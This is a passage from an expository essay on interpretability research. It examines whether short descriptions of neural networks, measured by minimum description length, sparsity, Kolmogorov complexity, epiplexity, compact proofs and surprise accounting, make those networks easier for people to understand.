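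### Why sparse derivatives may not give one short graph

The penalty applies to each token separately, so reusing the same connections across tokens does not reduce it. The two dictionaries have about 4.3 billion possible pairs of features. With 102 large derivatives per token, 42 million tokens would be enough to use every pair once, and Farnik and colleagues trained on 300 million. The graph of connections for all inputs could therefore be dense even if each token used only a small part of it.

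Suppose an output copies one of 1,000 inputs, chosen by a control signal. On any one token, apart from the control signal, only the selected input has a nonzero derivative, and naming that input takes ten bits. But the full graph needs connections from all 1,000 inputs and a mechanism for choosing among them. The derivatives do not show this mechanism, and listing them for more tokens only shows more of the inputs it can choose.

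A derivative could also miss the effect of a large change. Farnik and colleagues tested this by lowering active input features by 1, a large change given that their median value is 2.5. In 97.7 percent of pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted the change in the output feature. This is convincing evidence that derivatives can handle large changes in those pairs, but the test changed only one feature at a time and held the others fixed. The same pair could also have a different derivative on another token, as in the copying example, and then one number per connection would not be enough.

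Farnik and colleagues accept that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply a sparse computational graph. Sparse weights avoid this problem because a connection with zero weight is absent for every input. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes the certainty that these connections are absent as the main advantage of weight sparsity, and weighs it against the very high cost of training.

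### Training on description length itself

A third group of experiments makes the number of bits part of the training objective. Lan and colleagues evolved recurrent networks using an objective that included the bits needed to encode their units, connections and weights, and compared them with 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks. Some of the standard networks had an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights towards zero. Others had an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights. A network with one of these penalties was the best standard network on only one task.

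Most of the networks with short descriptions were readable and small, with seven to ten units including inputs and outputs. One network predicted strings of a's followed by equally many b's by using one hidden unit as a counter, which rose by 1 for each a and fell by 1 for each b. For strings with n a's, m b's and n + m c's, the search found a network that needed only one counter, where a programmer might expect two. Another network learned to add binary numbers from 400 examples, and Lan and colleagues proved that it was correct for numbers of any length.

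The method failed on strings that mix matched parentheses with matched brackets. Processing these strings requires a stack, a memory that keeps track of which opening symbol came last. Lan and colleagues built a suitable 23-unit network by hand, with a total description length of 147,804 bits. The best network found by the search had a total of 148,497 bits. The correct network was therefore better by 693 bits under the criterion, but the search did not find it.

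Abudy, Well and colleagues separated the objective from the search in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started from networks that already solved each task and let an evolutionary search change both the wiring and the weights. If an objective is good, the search should keep the correct network or find a better one. They report the bits for the network and for the training data separately, and adding the two gives these totals:

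| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 1,668 | 1,958 | 2,115 | 1,918 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 1,725 | 1,849 | 2,079 | 2,197 |
| Matched parentheses | 1,657 | 2,241 | 2,619 | 1,859 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2,457 | 3,639 | 4,245 | 3,750 |
| Nested additions | 3,012 | 3,808 | 3,761 | 5,481 |
| Simple English sentences | 2,646 | 3,424 | 3,532 | 4,767 |

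MDL should give the shortest descriptions, since it minimises description length. The results for L1 are more informative, because L1 is a common way to encourage sparse connections. In two of the six tasks, L1 gave a longer description than no penalty, although the searches without a penalty limited the size of the network. For matched parentheses, the L1 network took 640 more bits to describe than the MDL network and saved only 56 bits in encoding the training data. Its predictions on test strings were 7.5 percent worse than the best possible, compared with 0.1 percent for MDL.

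L1 penalises large weights rather than complicated ones. A weight of 0.02234 gets a smaller penalty than a weight of 0.1 but takes many more bits, because as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10. L1 still produced networks that took more bits when Abudy and colleagues gave both methods the same fixed wiring and let the search change only weights and biases. For equal numbers of a's and b's, the network took 139 bits under MDL and 217 under L1. The number of connections is therefore a poor substitute for the number of bits when weights can have any precision.

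MDL also shortened the three largest starting networks by between 44 and 55 percent. For nested additions, the shorter network was as accurate as the original. For parentheses and brackets, the shorter network took 252 fewer bits to encode, but the training data took about 9 more, and the network's predictions on test strings were 2 percent worse than the best possible. MDL therefore replaced a correct network with an approximation, although Abudy and colleagues present it as favouring correct solutions. If the extra bits for the data grew in proportion to the number of strings, the correct network would give the shorter total description with about 29 times as much training data.

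These experiments are hard to repeat on large networks because gradient descent cannot minimise the number of bits needed to write a fraction. Abudy and colleagues could test only the other objectives with gradient descent, and these moved the weights away from the correct solutions. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) had earlier found a similar problem in LSTMs, a standard kind of recurrent network. LSTMs trained with either L1 or L2 regularisation did not learn the correct rule for equal numbers of a's and b's, even though they could represent it.

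### Learning the wiring of a known function

For most tasks, nobody knows how many connections a network needs. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) built target functions whose structure they knew, mostly by combining functions of two variables. Their method, LeWi, gives each neuron a position in a three-dimensional space and connects neurons in neighbouring layers only if they are close enough. Training adjusts both the positions and the weights. It includes no penalty on the number of connections, so any sparsity comes from reducing prediction error.

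Before training, 61 percent of the possible connections were present. After training on most of the targets made from small functions, 29 to 40 percent remained. On a target that combined many variables in a single function, the share stayed close to 61 percent. Adding irrelevant inputs lowered the share to between 24 and 31 percent for the targets made from small functions and to 42 percent for the target that combined many variables. The networks became sparser when the target had a sparse structure, but they were still hundreds of times denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

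The networks with fewer connections also predicted these targets better. Zhou and colleagues found that their error, averaged over a range of training-set sizes, was 20 to 56 percent lower than that of dense networks, depending on the structure. Dense networks did better on the target with one large function. A fixed random pattern of sparse connections did worse than LeWi on the structured targets, so sparsity alone does not explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues also grouped neurons by position and compared the connections between groups with the target's structure. The match was far from complete, but more than three times as good as for untrained or randomised networks.

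The smaller networks have 3,360 possible connections. With 30 percent present, identifying the connections takes about 2,960 bits and sending their weights takes 8,060, or about 11,000 in total. Sending all the weights of a dense network would take 26,900 bits. LeWi's error is also lower on these targets, so this is the clearest case here of sparse connections shortening the description without losing accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues did not try to compress the dense networks, which might also work with fewer or less precise weights.

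Another way to describe the wiring is to send three coordinates for each neuron's position, from which the receiver can calculate which neurons are connected. This assumes that 8 bits per coordinate are precise enough. In the smaller networks, the coordinates take 3,290 bits, slightly more than a list of the connections. In a larger network, where about 42 percent of the 29,760 possible connections are present, the coordinates take 12,700 bits and the list takes 29,200. The list is so long because the wiring is not very sparse, whereas the number of bits needed for the coordinates doesn't depend on how many connections are present.

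## Whether a short description is an understandable one

In Zhou and colleagues' larger network, sending the neurons' coordinates takes fewer than half as many bits as listing the connections. Someone with the list can look up whether two neurons are connected, but someone with only the coordinates has to calculate a distance, so the shorter description takes more effort to use. A sceptic can point to many cases like this, and to the more basic difficulty that the number of bits depends on the code.

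### How much depends on the code

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual way to measure length without designing a special code. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If x has a program of p bits in language A, someone using language B can write an interpreter for A and attach the same program. The total is p bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. An interpreter for B written in A does the same job in the other direction, so

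|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages but not on x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute this result, known as the invariance theorem, to the universality of Turing machines, each of which can run any other's programs.

C becomes negligible as a data set grows, but an explanation of one network has a fixed size, and C can be larger than the difference in length between two explanations. Suppose C is 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of code. Changing the language could then lengthen one explanation by 10,000 bits and shorten the other by as much, so the two languages are certain to agree on which is shorter only if the lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits. In Gauderis and colleagues' small classifier, the separated version was 352 bits shorter than the undivided one.

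A designer can also choose a language that gives any particular object a short description. For example, they could take an existing language, put a 1 in front of every program, and let a single 0 mean "print GPT-2's weights". GPT-2 would then have a one-bit description, and every other program would be only one bit longer. MDL rules out designing such a code after seeing the network. But a receiver who has already downloaded GPT-2 can identify it from a bit or two, and learns nothing from those bits about how the model works.

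The theorem applies only to languages in which any program can be written. Most codes that interpretability researchers use are much narrower, and there is no limit to how much the lengths they give for the same object can differ. For example, the circulant map with a million connections takes 8,000 bits in a code that has a symbol for circulant matrices and 8 million bits in a code that lists every weight.

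Nobody can fully check that an explanation is the shortest one. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies that any given formal system has a limit L, and that no proof in the system can show that a particular string's complexity is greater than L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. If an explanation of a network is longer than that, nobody can prove that it is the shortest, though someone may find a shorter one.

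### Short descriptions that explain nothing

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) regard good explanations as compressions, but they doubt that a zip file generally gives more understanding than the original file. Compressed files are hard to read because compression removes repetition, which readers often rely on. Any pattern left in the output would allow more compression, so the output of a very good compressor looks random.

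A program can restore a compressed file with very little computation, but people need time and attention to decode a description, and description length doesn't measure that. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, shows how much this can matter. It learned from the rules of a game without any human examples, and Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe. A short program, together with its random seed, is therefore a nearly complete description of a large network that plays better than any person. The program reproduces every weight exactly, but someone who wanted to know why the network chose a particular move would learn almost nothing from reading it.

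Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that what counts as a good explanation also depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to do with the explanation. The explanation of Yip and colleagues' modular-addition layer takes fewer than 50 bits only for a receiver who knows trigonometry. A network might also use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. A description that used those concepts could be very short and still useless to human readers.

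### Choosing a code to suit people

Gauderis and colleagues accept that a shorter representation can be harder to interpret. They respond by designing the code around what people find simple. More probable items get shorter codewords, so a researcher can shorten the descriptions of the kinds of representation that people are expected to understand by assigning them high probability.

Ideally, the code would be comonotonic with interpretation, meaning that if M′ takes no more bits to represent than M, it also takes no more bits for people to interpret. Any rewriting that shortens the representation would then satisfy the parsimony criterion, because it saves bits on the representation and adds none to the interpretation.

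The proof is short because its premise, that shorter representations are never harder to interpret, almost states its conclusion, that shortening a representation never makes it harder to interpret. Checking the premise for a real code would require measuring how hard many representations are to interpret, which the code was meant to avoid. The premise is also very strong. It applies in both directions when two representations have the same length, so they must be exactly equally hard to interpret. The parsimony criterion requires much less. A rewriting that saves 200 bits and makes interpretation 50 bits harder would satisfy it but violate the comonotonic condition.

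Still, if researchers fix the code before they study a network, the code becomes a hypothesis about people that an experiment could refute. Gauderis and colleagues also reply that their results do not assume that networks are understandable. They argue that if nobody can find a shorter representation under a comonotonic code, that indicates the network's parts have no simpler interpretation.

This reply is logically sound. Under a comonotonic code, a representation that was easier to interpret would also have to be shorter, so if no shorter one exists, no easier one does. But a failed search doesn't prove no shorter one exists. Lan and colleagues' evolutionary search missed a network for matching parentheses and brackets that was 693 bits better than the one it found. The code might also lack a short word for the regularity the network uses. A failure to compress is therefore informative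 only to the extent that the search was thorough and the code matches what people find easy.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest that readers who don't believe compressible networks are understandable treat the preference for them as a hope. If the hope is wrong, the code is merely longer than necessary, and its worst-case guarantees still hold. Those guarantees cover the number of bits, not whether anyone will understand the result.

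### Explanatory optimism

The choice of code rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the knowledge implicit in it belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The strong version says they can understand everything that matters. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory.

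Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this principle to the universality of computers. Just as a universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other in the same explanatory complexity class. They leave the definition of these classes to later work and do not argue that the principle is true. They present the principle as an assumption interpretability researchers already rely on, since the field could not succeed if most of what networks do were beyond human understanding.

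The comparison also suggests why the principle might not help much. One computer can simulate another but may take an enormous amount of time. A person with a pencil could in principle do all of GPT-2's arithmetic for one token without understanding the model any better.

Even if the principle is true, it implies only that some understandable explanation exists for most important behaviour, and the shortest explanation might be a different one. To link brevity to understanding, Gauderis and colleagues also assume that the regularities a network exploits are often the ones people use to think about the same task. This is plausible for a model that classifies animals by colour, but harder to judge for a model that does something people do badly or not at all.

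### Simplicity and the other virtues

The follow-up paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the properties that make one explanation better than another. An explanation must first be valid, which means that it describes causes inside the model and makes predictions that could prove false. Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three virtues the most important: simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, or success in predicting new data.

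Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness is the explanation's description length given what the reader already knows, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The number of active features in an SAE measures parsimony, and Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed using conciseness instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this was an improvement, but they say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

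An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

log P(data given explanation) − complexity of explanation.

If complexity is measured in bits, this quantity is the length of a two-part code with the sign reversed. So an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit shortens the total message, and two of the three leading virtues are forms of description length. SAE explanations can be easy to vary, because some features that help to reconstruct the activations have little effect on the model's output. A researcher could change those features without contradicting anything the model does.

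Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these properties virtues because they regard them as signs that an explanation is true. That is a good reason to prefer the shorter of two explanations that fit equally well, but ease of understanding is a separate reason. The two can conflict, because a true explanation may be hard for most people to follow.

### A receiver with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers who can't wait. They consider only programs that assign probabilities to the data within T steps, and among these they choose the program P that minimises

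length of P + expected value of log2 (1/P(X)),

where X is the data. This is a two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of the chosen program the epiplexity of the data, and the second term its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to them.

A pseudorandom generator, of the kind used in encryption software, can expand a secret seed of 256 bits into a million digits that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of the digits is tiny, because the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce them. But an observer with limited time and no seed can't find this short description. For such an observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

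Conway's Game of Life shows that a longer model may be better for an observer with limited time. In this game, simple rules determine which cells of a grid are on at each step, and patterns such as gliders emerge that move and interact in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules and the starting position, but one with little time does better to learn the kinds of pattern and how they behave, which takes more bits to state but avoids simulating every cell. Explanations of neural networks are similarly meant to help limited observers, since anyone with the weights can already run the network.

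To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues trained a neural network on the data and added up how far its loss on each training token was above its final loss. For example, if the loss averages half a bit above the final loss over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. They also developed a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data generated by another, and the two methods mostly ranked data sets similarly.

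Gauderis and colleagues mention epiplexity as a possible improvement on their own measure, because ordinary description length is a poor model of people. But epiplexity's limit on computing steps is also only a rough model of people. Human readers have small working memories and depend on familiar concepts, whereas the neural networks used to estimate epiplexity handle millions of numbers easily. Finzi and colleagues' definition allows other limits, such as one on memory. Epiplexity was also designed to measure how much there is to learn from a data set, and a high value is often desirable. It does not indicate which of two explanations of a network a person would find easier to understand.

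### Shorter proofs of a model's accuracy

Another approach is to test whether an explanation can be used to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a small transformer to prove that it is accurate. If the researchers have understood the model, they should be able to prove this without checking every input.

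The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no ordinary neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 percent. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

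Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument that the program's result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is approximately the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions, which use different amounts of their knowledge about the model. The table gives some of the results. The original paper rounded the values in the last two columns to powers of two.

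| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also treats the smaller numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also replaces the attention scores with a simpler matrix | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

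The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much they had not understood. If the explanation is correct, this is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour. With no explanation, they would have to look up 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million possible inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

Proofs that used more understanding of the model were generally shorter. The clearest evidence that understanding helps beyond shortening a proof comes from proofs of similar length. Some parts of the model barely change with one of their inputs, and a proof that used this fact guaranteed an accuracy of 70.2 percent, while an otherwise similar proof guaranteed 34.9 percent. Explanations that matched a model more closely also tended to give better guarantees. The guaranteed accuracy was higher when the attention scores were closer to the simple pattern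 the proof assumed, although in the clearest case this accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation.

Compact proofs avoid the problem with AlphaZero's training program because their length includes calculation, which description length leaves out. A proof that required retraining the network would involve far too many operations to be short. But the experiment doesn't show that the shorter proofs are easier to understand. Gross and colleagues studied the model before writing the proofs, and they measured understanding with a formula instead of testing readers. They also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

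The method has trouble with errors that have no known structure. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the actual errors were small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with modular addition, where their fast proof allowed an error many times larger than the real one. Larger networks have more places for such errors to build up.

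Compact proofs have helped to settle a disagreement about how networks learn group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. Two earlier teams had given explanations that, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, were inconsistent with each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a more complete explanation that combines the two, and uses it to prove guarantees for a large fraction of the trained models. Many of the models for which the proof failed turned out not to fit the explanation.

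Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but with features shared between layers. A general procedure for doing this would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

### Counting surprises

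The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways nobody has reason to expect. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed heuristic explanations instead. In these, one assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out, much as mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 although nobody has proved it. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs were.

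ARC scores such explanations with a rule that resembles a two-part code:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

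| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates in the two halves are also swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the gate is an OR lowers the surprise of each TRUE output from 1 bit to 0.415. Specifying OR rather than AND takes one bit. The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits, one for each matching pair of positions, and by itself raises the chance of TRUE only from 75 to 78 percent. Another seven bits specify that each remaining AND in one half is matched by an OR in the other. This makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true and the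 output is no longer surprising.

The 23-bit explanation is the shortest in the table and is also easy to understand, which is encouraging. However, the step before it reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who kept only the changes that saved a worthwhile number of bits would probably have stopped there and missed the explanation.

The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which is correct but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. Unlike ordinary MDL, ARC's surprise accounting treats the circuit as given and counts the coincidences an explanation needs. The total still depends on the choice of code. Pointing out the OR gate takes one bit if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely, but four bits if all 16 possible functions of two inputs were equally likely.

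ARC does not require its explanations to be readable by a person. It hopes to find explanations of real networks by gradient descent and use them to check for dangerous behaviour, and it describes them as mathematical objects that would replace explanations in words. If a network has memorised a set of facts and no explanation has lower total surprise than a lookup table, ARC considers the table good enough. Like compact proofs, surprise accounting therefore ties brevity to something researchers can check, but they check how well an explanation accounts for the network, not whether a reader understands it.

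### What ratings show

Asking people is the direct way to find out whether short descriptions are easier to understand. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, developed a convenient test. A rater sees five short texts, four of which activate a particular SAE feature, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

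Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65 percent of the time on average. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on about one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, so automated ratings could make much larger studies practical.

The results can't show whether brevity helps, because every SAE in the study had exactly 32 active features. Paulo and Belrose also question whether a feature needs a short description in words to be understandable. A person may recognise when a feature will be active without being able to state the rule, just as people recognise faces they can't describe. If so, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation is a poor measure of how hard the feature is to understand.

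The test also examines one feature at a time. In earlier work closer to the sender and receiver of MDL, Paulo and Belrose replaced an SAE's activations with ones predicted from explanations in words, then ran the model on the predictions. They describe the results as mostly negative. A receiver who can tell roughly when each feature is active may still be unable to rebuild the activations accurately enough for the model to work.

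Automated measures cannot simply replace human judgement. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares standard interpretability measures for SAEs trained on image models. The measures did not correlate with one another, or with a caption-based score that matched people's judgements in a user study. Shorter descriptions might therefore rate as more interpretable on one of these measures and less interpretable on another.

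The evidence on whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand is indirect. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged by eye that the features giving the shortest description of handwritten digits looked the most meaningful. Farnik and colleagues made the connections between features much sparser, and automated ratings of the features stayed about the same. The automated score that Mencattini and colleagues distrusted usually favoured SAEs with fewer active features and lower error. This is consistent with a preference for short descriptions, but such an SAE can still need more bits if its dictionary is larger.

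Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim come closest to testing whether sparse connections make a network easier to understand. They found reliable descriptions for a larger share of the nonzero weights in a sparse model than in a dense one. But they didn't have people rate those descriptions, and they compared two models rather than longer and shorter descriptions of the same model.

None of these studies gave people two equally accurate descriptions of one network, one shorter than the other, and then measured how well they understood each. The SAEs for handwritten digits would be a simple place to start, since they already have equal errors and known description lengths. Raters who did not know which SAE was which could try to predict how removing several features at once would change a digit. For language models, the same test would need SAEs matched for error, and people would have to predict changes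 in the model's output, which is harder than picking the odd text out of five.
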